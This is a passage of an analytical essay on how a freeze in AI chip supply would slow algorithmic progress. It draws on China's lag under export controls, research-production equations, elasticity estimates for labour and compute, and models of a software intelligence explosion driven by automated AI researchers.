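DeepSeek's published experiments used about as much compute per innovation as Meta's. In Barnett's catalogue, DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts took 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, latent attention 1.6 × 10^23 and multi-token prediction 1.7 × 10^23. Each would have taken the 2,048 H800s about two days. Meta's researchers used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP for the Llama 3 scaling experiments and 3.9 × 10^23 for their own earlier work on multi-token prediction. The similarity does not support Barnett's expectation that scarcity would lead researchers to run smaller experiments, though DeepSeek may not have been short enough of chips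 for that to happen.

### The lag behind American models

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier during that time was American. Epoch AI also found that the best models with downloadable parameters, many of which are Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026.

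Other estimates from 2026 vary. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had found a performance gap of only 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the lag at about eight months. In an online discussion of that result, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one participant thought DeepSeek might be well tuned for public benchmarks and weaker on unseen tasks, but pointed out that only the US government could run some of the tests. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a possible lag of up to nine months.

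Part of the disagreement comes from how the lag is defined. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model seldom has exactly the same score as an American one. Comparing it with the next lower-scoring American model overstates the lag, and comparing it with the next higher-scoring one understates it. Fitting smooth trend lines to both countries' models avoids this problem.

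A lag of four to eight months is about what one would expect from the chip shortage alone. The United States has received roughly seven times as much of the AI computing power sold since 2022 as China has. If efficiency triples each year, Chinese developers would reach any given capability about 11 months after American ones. If it improves tenfold, as Ho guesses, the delay would be about seven months. Both estimates assume that developers in the two countries have equally good methods, that their training runs are in proportion to these stocks, and that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year.

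The measured lag therefore suggests that Chinese methods are about as good as American ones, and perhaps somewhat better. Chinese developers kept up with improvements in methods despite a sevenfold shortage of chips, but this does not show that they could have made those improvements on their own.

### Why the Chinese case is an imperfect test

China's supply of chips slowed but did not stop. Nvidia sold Chinese companies less capable versions of its chips, such as the H800, and Huawei made its own. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies also rented computing power abroad. They therefore faced an easier situation than a freeze, in which the stock of chips does not grow.

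Stockpiles weaken the comparison less, because laboratories in a freeze would also keep the chips they already had. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls began.

A bigger problem is that DeepSeek relied on research from abroad. It developed only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett found in V3, and 11 came from outside China. These counts probably overstate the Chinese share, because developers tend to cite their own work. Chinese laboratories could use methods that better-equipped researchers had already discovered and published. In a worldwide freeze, everyone would depend on research done with a fixed stock of chips.

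Chinese developers have also used distillation, training their models on answers from stronger American ones. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai, the company behind GLM-4.5, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but had not done so, partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Chinese models therefore followed American ones as quickly as they did partly because of American progress, and frontier developers do not have that kind of help.

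In testimony to the US House committee on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the shortage of computing power at Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even without export controls, Chinese laboratories would probably have had fewer chips than American ones.

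Most of these differences helped Chinese labs make more progress than they would have under a freeze. Their shortage of capital had the opposite effect, since leading American companies would enter a freeze with far more money and chips than DeepSeek ever had.

### What a tighter shortage is doing

Chinese developers describe chips as their main constraint. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder said in July that China was 6 to 18 months behind the United States, mainly because of limited computing power rather than a lack of talent. In November, DeepSeek cut off long conversations and limited daily use for non-paying users, according to *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026).

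A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres, which brings their situation closer to a freeze. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. GLM-5.5, another Chinese model, could be delayed to early 2027 or later. If Moonshot is right, a company that loses much of its computing power might still do useful research, but progress at roughly half its previous speed. Losing chips is harsher than a freeze, in which a company keeps the chips it has.

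### Does scarcity turn research towards efficiency?

DeepSeek is the standard example used to support the claim that a shortage of chips makes researchers more inventive. Its compressed attention saves scarce memory, and its engineers worked around the H800's slow connections between chips. Z.ai is a newer example. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

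But laboratories with plenty of chips also do efficiency research. American companies developed several of the methods in Barnett's list that save memory or computation, including training with 8-bit numbers and an earlier attention design that reduced the information stored about each token. Meta's researchers published on multi-token prediction before DeepSeek did. More efficient methods help any company, however many chips it owns. Scarcity may change which problems a laboratory works on first, but nobody knows how much efficiency research DeepSeek would have done with unlimited H100s.

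Companies can also respond to a shortage without improving their algorithms, by limiting customers' use (as DeepSeek did), delaying large training runs, or trying to get more hardware. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expected the latest restrictions to speed up China's efforts to make its own advanced chips.

Labs that are short of chips can also move into other fields, such as robotics. Zhou (2026), in *The Chip Squeeze Is Real. So Is the Strategic Bet*, reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were all recruiting for robotics in early December, partly because chips were scarce and the largest pretraining runs had become hard to afford. Zhou also thinks the companies are deliberately betting that success in robotics will depend less on raw computing power. A worldwide freeze might weaken the incentive to move into robotics,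 because American competitors would no longer be buying more chips every year, and a better language-model algorithm would be one of the few ways left to get ahead of them.

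## Whether experiments or ideas limit research

People who improve AI algorithms disagree about what holds them back. A contestant in the NanoGPT speedrun said it was a lack of ideas, while DeepSeek's founder said it was a lack of computing power. Both may be right about their own work, because DeepSeek's experiments took far more computation than a speedrun test.

A chip freeze would leave laboratories with the compute they already had for experiments, but that compute would stop growing each year. How much this slows research depends on how much past progress came from the growth and whether researchers could make up for losing it.

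### The research equation

Most models of AI progress borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research adds to technology:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and δ is a constant. R is research effort, the combined input from experiment compute and labour. The exponent λ lies between 0 and 1 and allows for duplication, since two teams working at once will sometimes find the same thing. If λ were 0.7, twice the effort would give about 1.6 times the progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

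growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

As efficiency rises, the same effort produces a smaller percentage gain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that researchers have already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from web data, and correcting the balance between a model's parameter count and the amount of text it trains on.

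In this equation, efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing. The return to research, λ/β, then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. Tadepalli compares gains in the efficiency of running models with the growth of laboratory staff and gets 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52). On either estimate, each doubling of cumulative research effort has roughly doubled efficiency.

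Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year and research effort suddenly stops growing. If λ and β are both 1, efficiency then rises by the same absolute amount every year, and after three years it is 4.3 times its starting level, compared with 27 times if the tripling had continued. If both are 0.5, the return to research is still 1, but efficiency reaches 7 times its starting level. Progress slows gradually in both cases because research effort stays constant rather than falling.

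A chip freeze would hold computing power constant, but laboratories could still hire people. Whether algorithms keep improving therefore also depends on how well extra labour can replace experiments.

### Replacing experiments with labour

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. Economists usually build it into a formula for research effort:

R = [γ × E^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

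E is experiment compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = E^γ × L^(1 − γ).

Take a laboratory with one unit of each input and equal weights, and double its labour while experiment compute stays fixed:

- At σ = 0.5, research effort rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/2) = 1.33.
- At σ = 1, it rises to √2 = 1.41.
- At σ = 2, it rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √2)² = 1.46.

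The three results are close together, but they move far apart when labour grows much more.

| Labour multiplied by | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Any amount | Never above 2 | No limit | No limit |

When the elasticity is below 1, the fixed input limits how much the laboratory can produce. At σ = 0.5, even a million researchers could not make it more than twice as productive.

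The elasticity matters less if labour grows only through ordinary hiring. Suppose a laboratory planned to quadruple both its staff and its experiment compute, which would have quadrupled its research effort. If a freeze stops the growth in compute, quadrupling the staff alone raises effort by a factor of 1.6 at σ = 0.5, 2 at σ = 1 and 2.25 at σ = 2. In all three cases, the laboratory loses about half or more of the effort it expected. The elasticity would matter much more if labour grew a hundredfold, as it might if AI systems worked as researchers.

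### Evidence from company budgets

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year between 2014 and 2024.

Their method assumes that a company buys its research as cheaply as it can, so it uses more of an input when that input gets cheaper. How strongly it shifts reveals the elasticity:

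ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of computation. If wages double relative to the price of computation and the company responds by using four times as much computation per employee, σ is 2. If it uses only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5. Each company gets its own constant, so permanent differences between companies do not affect the estimate.

The data were rough. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and otherwise mostly from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they divided Epoch AI's estimates of each laboratory's training compute by three, a ratio based on the press reports about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

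One study estimated an elasticity of substitution between computation and labour of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As computation became far cheaper relative to labour, the laboratories used far more of it per employee. If labour can replace computation as readily as this estimate suggests, a laboratory could get through a freeze in chip supply fairly well by adding labour.

But the total amount of computation may be the wrong measure, because useful experiments may have to grow along with the models. A test that was informative about GPT-2 might reveal little about GPT-4. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run:

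near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x accounts for researchers learning from tests smaller than the full run. If they can rely on tests a thousandth of its size, x is 1,000.

With this input, the estimated elasticity was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments rises with them.

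### Why the two estimates disagree

The versions differ because computation got much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments got more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of computation fell. Laboratories seemed to be substituting chips for people when they bought much more computation per employee, but they seemed unable to do without near-frontier experiments, which they kept running despite the rising price.

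The second finding depends on the assumption that research compute was always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, whatever the laboratories did. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed.

The assumption also affects the estimate of σ. For the near-frontier version, Whitfill and Wu add training compute to the right-hand side of their equation. Research compute, on the left-hand side, is training compute divided by three, so the same quantity is on both sides. The estimate of σ then depends only on how headcount moved with wages and compute prices at a given level of training compute, and it contains no independent information about experiments.

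The assumption that experiments use a third as much compute as final training runs is probably wrong. Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much as its final training runs in 2024. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, neither estimate would be biased, because multiplying every figure for research compute by 27 changes only the constant. But if experiments took a growing share of compute over the decade, both estimates are unreliable. No laboratory has published the yearly breakdown needed to check this.

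Whitfill and Wu reran both versions with different samples and methods.

| Variation | σ with raw computation | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may have begun to help with research | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only, which has the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
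| Local wages used to isolate changes in the cost of labour | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line at 1. With a standard error of 0.10, it is compatible with an elasticity of exactly 1. They also point out that if the raw-computation version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer.

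In both versions, it is also hard to separate the effect of prices from everything else that changed over the decade. Compute per employee rose as computation became cheaper, but companies had other reasons to buy more of it, including the discovery of scaling laws and a large increase in investment. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) call the findings inconclusive.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) uses a different method and supports a value between the two. It covers 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021, and measures how far each model improved on the accepted baseline of its time, how much computation it took, and how strong its authors' research records were. The estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1. This evidence comes from individual projects instead of company budgets, so it avoids the guess about research compute.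 But the models were far smaller than today's language models, and few of these projects could have run into the problem of near-frontier experiments.

### Near-frontier experiments in a freeze

If the number of near-frontier experiments limits research, a freeze in chip supply might slow it less than the near-zero elasticity suggests. The largest training run would stop growing along with the stock of chips, so labs could run as many near-frontier experiments as before.

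A freeze in the supply of chips would stop the decline in the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run. Davidson notes in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this number has fallen over the past ten years because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. If training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year and the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold, the number falls by more than a third every year.

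Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version assumes a constant number of near-frontier experiments, yet efficiency in their data kept improving several-fold a year. Taken literally, this means that a constant number of such experiments was enough for rapid progress, so it should also be enough during a freeze. An elasticity near zero suggests that even a huge increase in labour would do little to speed up research, but it is not evidence that research would slow down when the number of experiments stopped changing.

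In the raw-computation version, by contrast, growth in total computation contributed to past progress, so research would slow when that growth ended unless labour rose enough to compensate. An elasticity of 2.58 means that more labour could compensate, but it does not show that labour would increase.

Laboratories might still choose to run fewer near-frontier experiments. Under the earlier assumptions about its fleet, OpenAI's experiment chips at the end of 2025 could complete about 90 runs of 10^26 FLOP a year. If OpenAI responded to the freeze by training for longer, and its largest run grew from 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the same chips could complete only about 22 experiments of the new size a year. Training for longer would give the company a better model now but slow its later research.

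### What researchers say

Surveys offer a more direct way to measure how much computation matters, because researchers can say how they would fare with more or less of it. If σ is close to 1, the answer comes down to the exponent γ, and

γ = ln(change in research output) / ln(change in experiment compute)

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI systems will automate AI research. The surveys and interviews behind it imply that multiplying experiment compute by ten multiplies research effort by about 2.5, which makes γ equal to ln 2.5 / ln 10, or 0.40. A separate estimate, from an online discussion of export controls, is that algorithms would improve about half as fast if the same researchers had a fifth of the compute, which makes γ equal to ln 2 / ln 5, or 0.43. The survey of researchers for AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* implies about the same exponent.

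These numbers are guesses by people in the same small community, so they are not fully independent. The computer-vision evidence is more objective and gives a similar answer. Besiroglu and colleagues used the measured effects of computation and researchers' skill to calculate that a company using its money well would spend between 29 and 44 per cent of its research budget on computation. When σ is 1, that share equals γ.

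The same evidence suggests that adding computation and skill raises the speed of progress less than it raises research effort. In their combined estimates for two vision tasks, the exponents on the rate of progress were only 0.15 to 0.18 for computation and 0.28 to 0.30 for skill. Doubling both inputs would therefore speed up progress by only about a third to two-fifths, and ten times more computation alone would make it about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

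Companies' spending suggests a larger role for computation. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company minimises its costs, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' salaries. If the rest paid for computation, γ could be as high as two-thirds. This is an upper estimate because development costs include the final training run, which is not an experiment.

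The exponent determines how much of the growth in research effort a freeze would remove. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, and Tadepalli cites an estimate that its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. The table assumes that experiment compute would have grown as fast as total compute without the freeze, and that hiring continues at the same rate during it.

| Basis for the exponent | γ | Effort from ten times more compute | Yearly growth in effort before the freeze | Yearly growth in effort during the freeze |
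|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys and interviews | 0.40 | 2.5× | 2.9× | 1.6× |
| Guess about a fivefold cut | 0.43 | 2.7× | 2.9× | 1.6× |
| Computer-vision papers | 0.29–0.44 | 1.9–2.8× | 2.7–2.9× | 1.8–1.6× |
| Spending shares | 0.67 | 4.6× | 3.3× | 1.3× |

If the researchers' guesses are right, computation accounted for roughly half of the growth in research effort and hiring for the rest. If spending shares are the better guide, computation accounted for about three-quarters. If computation stopped growing and the return to research were 1, efficiency would eventually grow at the same rate as effort, so its growth would slow from threefold a year to between 1.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

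The last column assumes an optimistic rate of hiring. A laboratory that had moved chips from customers to research would have less revenue for salaries, and it could not keep doubling its staff for long even in good times. If hiring stopped along with the supply of new chips, research effort would stop growing.

### The case that experiments are the bottleneck

Davidson thinks the bottleneck is weaker than many people believe, but he sets out the opposing argument. Nobody can work out from theory alone which changes to an AI model will help, so researchers have to run experiments, which need chips. They can plan their experiments better, but only up to a point. Meanwhile the easy ideas run out, and each further improvement takes more experiments than the last. Once the planning is as good as it can be, progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down.

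Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes AI laboratories as already limited by the computing power available for experiments, not by the number of researchers. In the AI Futures Project's model, faster coding matters less and less because the extra experiments have to wait for chips. Josephson reports that the algorithms that help most in large training runs also take the most computation to find and validate. This fits Barnett's figures, in which the computation used to develop each published innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year.

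Some economists use estimates from other industries. Epoch AI cited an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research resembled manufacturing and the two inputs had equal weight, unlimited labour on a fixed stock of chips could make progress at most five or six times as fast as it is now. Davidson's range of economic estimates, from about 0.45 to 0.87, implies a ceiling between 2 and 100 times the present speed.

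Those ceilings apply to a world with an enormous supply of researchers. The start of a freeze would be closer to today's situation, and the ceilings are little help in judging whether today's staff could keep up its current pace on today's chips. The argument that ideas get harder to find matters more there, because it applies however many researchers there are.

### Three ways to get more from the same chips

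Davidson's replies start from the point that research depends on experiments rather than directly on chips, and that researchers can increase the number of useful experiments they run per chip.

Researchers might learn to predict how a large run will behave from tests that use an ever smaller fraction of its computation. This would raise x in Whitfill and Wu's second version. If reliable tests needed a thousandth of the frontier run's computation instead of a hundredth, the same chips could run ten times as many.

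Pearce and Song's tiny models and the training method Muon show that small tests can be enough, but sparse attention would have failed a small test. For gains that depend on scale, researchers need to test at least two or three model sizes and have a reliable way to extrapolate from the results.

The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that more labour could get much more insight out of limited computation by improving the design of experiments, catching subtle bugs before they ruin a run, and stopping failing runs early. Suppose nine experiments in ten fail, and a laboratory learns to recognise and stop the failures a third of the way through. Its average experiment would then use 40 per cent as much computation as before, so the same chips could run 2.5 times as many experiments. That gain would equal about a year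 of growth in the world's stock of chips.

A laboratory can make a gain like that only once, because it cannot stop a run before it has produced any results. The interviewed researchers guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster overall, but stressed that they were very uncertain. They also expected the time experiments take to remain a constraint, however much labour was available.

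An algorithm that halves the computation needed to reach a given capability also halves the computation needed for an experiment at that capability. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that algorithmic improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. A laboratory could therefore run more experiments of a given quality every year, even with a fixed stock of chips.

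A sceptic can answer that experiments have to keep up with the frontier. If a laboratory uses its better algorithms to train a more capable model on the same chips, an experiment at the new frontier needs as much compute as before. Whitfill and Wu likewise argue that better algorithms raise the effective compute of experiments and of the training run in equal proportion, so the ratio between them does not change.

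Davidson replies that if the falling number of near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it has not.

This is Davidson's best argument, but the historical record supports it less than he assumes. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the measured gain in efficiency to two inventions whose advantage grew as training runs got larger. Measured progress could therefore have continued even if a shortage of near-frontier experiments was slowing the discovery of new methods. A freeze would end the growth in training runs and expose any such slowdown. Davidson's reply is more convincing for data and post-training, where gains have been large and depend less on the size of the biggest run.

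### Other routes and the limits of the formula

Davidson also doubts that a single elasticity describes AI research. The formula treats research as limited by its scarcest input, but a laboratory has several routes to a better model and needs only one to work. It can collect better data, improve the software that lets a model use tools, or study small models. If chips are scarce, it will move its people to whichever route needs the fewest chips. The AI Futures Project accepts that such a shift is plausible and says its model leaves it out.

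This fits a general pattern in estimates of substitution, which tend to show that labour and capital replace each other poorly over a year or so but better over longer periods. Davidson cites Jones's explanation that firms cannot use a sudden influx of workers well with their old methods, but in time invent new ones that suit the new balance of inputs. A freeze of three to five years might be long enough for AI laboratories to do the same. They have spent a decade choosing research methods that make good use of plentiful chips, and have had little reason to develop methods that do without them.

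Davidson guesses that the elasticity lies between about 0.83 and 1. He finds that predictions within that range differ little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He concedes that the bottleneck could take effect much sooner, and he presents the note as rough and open to revision.

### How to find out

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the existing debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. That would be expensive, but using AI labour instead of human labour would make it cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers,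 twice the compute, and twice both.

Asking managers about a doubling may not be enough to determine the elasticity. In the example with equal weights, twice the researchers gives 1.33 times the effort at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.46 times at an elasticity of 2, and few managers could tell those apart. Ten times the researchers would give a much clearer difference, 1.8 times the effort compared with 4.3. Managers could probably answer the question about compute more reliably, because at a laboratory whose computing power quadruples every year, they have seen it grow tenfold in under two years, though never while the number of researchers stayed the same.

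## AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

Hiring could replace only part of the research effort lost in a freeze, but a laboratory could add AI researchers much faster than human ones. If a better algorithm halves the computation that an AI system needs for an hour's work, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it, and better training methods make each copy more capable. This larger workforce finds more improvements, which enlarge it again. If each round brings faster progress than the one before, AI progress keeps accelerating without new chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

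Ideas get harder to find, so each round of algorithmic improvement takes more research than the last. AI researchers also compete with experiments and training runs for the same chips.

In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used 88 of every 100 research chips for experiments and training and 12 for AI researchers. Suppose a laboratory starts from that split, AI systems do all the labour, and research effort is E^0.4 × K^0.6, where E is the number of experiment chips and K the number of chips running AI researchers. Research effort would then be highest with 40 chips for experiments and 60 for AI researchers. Moving to that split would nearly double research effort, even if all 88 chips had been running experiments and none had been training models. But the laboratory could do this only once, and it would then have less than half as many chips for experiments.

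Retraining also slows the loop, because a better training method makes AI researchers more capable only after the laboratory has trained a new model, which can take months.

### When growth accelerates

In the research equation, the growth rate of efficiency A is δ × R^λ / A^β, where R is research effort, λ accounts for duplicated work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the labour, their number rises in proportion to A, and experiment compute stays fixed, then whether growth accelerates depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI labour and experiments. Researchers have put this elasticity anywhere from about zero to 2.6.

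If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is below 1, growth cannot keep accelerating. A growing number of AI researchers share a fixed number of experimental results, so research effort approaches a ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find. Growth may still speed up for a while if labour was scarce at the start.

If the elasticity is exactly 1, growth accelerates when

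λ × (1 − γ) > β

where γ is the weight on experiment compute. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the pace of discovery by 2^(λ(1 − γ)). The same doubling makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. If λ and β are equal, as a return to research of 1 implies, growth slows down however small the weight on experiments is.

If the elasticity is above 1, AI researchers can eventually make progress with hardly any experiments per researcher, for example by working out a test's result without running it. Research effort then rises almost in proportion to the number of researchers, and the condition becomes λ > β.

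These conditions describe the long run, but a freeze might last only three years. The table shows how much efficiency would rise in that time if it was tripling yearly when the freeze began, assuming that labour and experiments have equal weight and λ is 1.

| Research labour during the freeze | Return to research of 1 (β = 1) | Return to research of 2 (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.3× | 7× |
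| AI researchers, elasticity 0.5 | 5.8× | 13× |
| AI researchers, elasticity 1 | 7× | 27× |
| AI researchers, elasticity 2 | 8× | 107× |

Steady tripling would give a 27-fold gain. With a return of 1, AI researchers help at every elasticity, but the gain ranges only from 5.8-fold to 8-fold. With a return of 2, the elasticity matters a great deal. Over a few years, then, knowing how fast ideas get harder to find is at least as important as knowing how well labour replaces experiments.

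The table also relies on the sceptics' assumption that useful experiments would not need less compute as algorithms improved. If the compute needed per experiment fell as fast as the number of AI researchers grew, both inputs would grow together, and the condition would be λ > β at any elasticity.

### Forethought's simulation

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate this loop for a laboratory with constant computing power. The simulation starts when AI has fully automated the laboratory's research, and 30 equally capable AI systems thinking 30 times as fast can replace each human researcher. They assume that half of recent AI progress came from more computation and half from software, which includes data and post-training as well as algorithms. They set the elasticity to 1 and hold experiment compute constant.

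Three uncertain quantities drive the results, and Davidson and Houlden drew values for each at random from a range.

| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress just after full automation, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| r, the return to software research, equal to λ(1 − γ)/β | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Efficiency gains left before software reaches its limits | 10^6 to 10^16 | – |

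Progress accelerates after the initial jump if r is above 1, which Davidson and Houlden think is about 60 per cent likely. If λ(1 − γ) is 0.6, each doubling of software takes 7 per cent less time than the one before when r is 1.2, and 26 per cent less when r is 3.6. When r is 0.4, each doubling takes 87 per cent longer. The simulation lowers r as software approaches its limits, so every simulated explosion eventually ends.

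Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60 per cent chance that the loop fits at least three years of ordinary AI progress into one year, and a roughly 20 per cent chance that it fits ten years into one. Since software supplied only half of past progress, three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. The three-year result depends mainly on the initial speed-up, because progress that starts fast enough reaches that total before it slows down much. The ten-year result also requires the limits on software to be more than ten orders of magnitude away, and r to stay high until software nears them.

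They are least sure about how far algorithms can improve. They estimate that an AI system trained with 10^28 FLOP could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it learned as efficiently as a human, and they guess at how much further it could go. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom they cite as sceptics, doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold.

Davidson and Houlden call constant computing power a conservative assumption, but in a chip freeze it would be correct. To keep overall progress at its old pace without new chips, software would have to improve twice as fast as before, which is the low end of their range for the initial speed-up. On their assumptions, a laboratory that had fully automated its research could therefore probably maintain its old pace of progress during a freeze, at least at first.

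It is harder to say whether a laboratory could reach full automation after the freeze began. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 would need about five and a half months to complete a training run of 10^28 FLOP, the size that Davidson and Houlden use in their estimate of the limits. The simulation also assumes that each doubling of effective compute improves capability as much as it has in recent years. That assumption would be wrong if many of the best algorithms only help in larger training runs.

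### Which chips run short

Two theory papers from autumn 2026 examine the loop in laboratories that have automated only part of their research. They differ over which use of chips could hold the loop back.

Cunningham and colleagues hold training compute fixed and allow a shortage of any kind of computation to weaken the loop: too few chips for experiments, for running AI researchers or for training. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

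return to research × rise in research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of ln A > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume a return to research of 1 and estimate that each 2.7-fold rise in effective compute adds about 6.5 points. Research effort would have to rise by about 15 per cent for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

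Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9 per cent for each point on the index. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive by spring 2026, and the estimate spreads that gain over the 16 points the index rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

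Another of their formulas gives a lower figure. If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, the rise in research effort per point equals the share of its research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of a smarter AI researcher relative to more copies of the old one. They put that relative value at 0.15 to 0.3, so Anthropic's 12 per cent share in July would give a rise of only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Even at the top of the range, a 15 per cent rise per point would require spending more than half the research budget on running AI researchers. In a freeze, much of the extra spending would have to come out of experiments.

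Limited training compute could also stop the loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, and capability then stays constant until more chips arrive. Past algorithmic gains grew with the size of training runs, which suggests a limit of this kind. But Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have favoured algorithms that benefit from scale because they expected more chips every year, and might look for other kinds during a long shortage.

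They also expect growth spurts, because AI will probably speed up some parts of the work before others. Suppose a training run has two steps that use the same amount of compute, and AI improves only one. Even if that step came to need no compute, the run would still need half as much as before, and progress would stall until AI could improve the other step. METR's tests in the NanoGPT speedrun showed a similar pattern. Agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars a run, and more agent time would have added little. People went on improving the record at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent.

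Tadepalli treats only the chips that run AI researchers as scarce. In this theory, AI research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and AI can do some while people must do the rest. Laboratories can get more from their AI researchers by improving efficiency, which raises the amount of work each chip does on the automated tasks, or capability, which raises the share of tasks that AI can do. An explosion needs both, because the human tasks become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, and the same AI workforce must cover more and more tasks if only capability improves.

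Both conditions are ratios of growth rates that researchers can measure, at least roughly:

growth of efficiency / growth of research effort > 1

shrinkage of the human-only share / [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort] > 1

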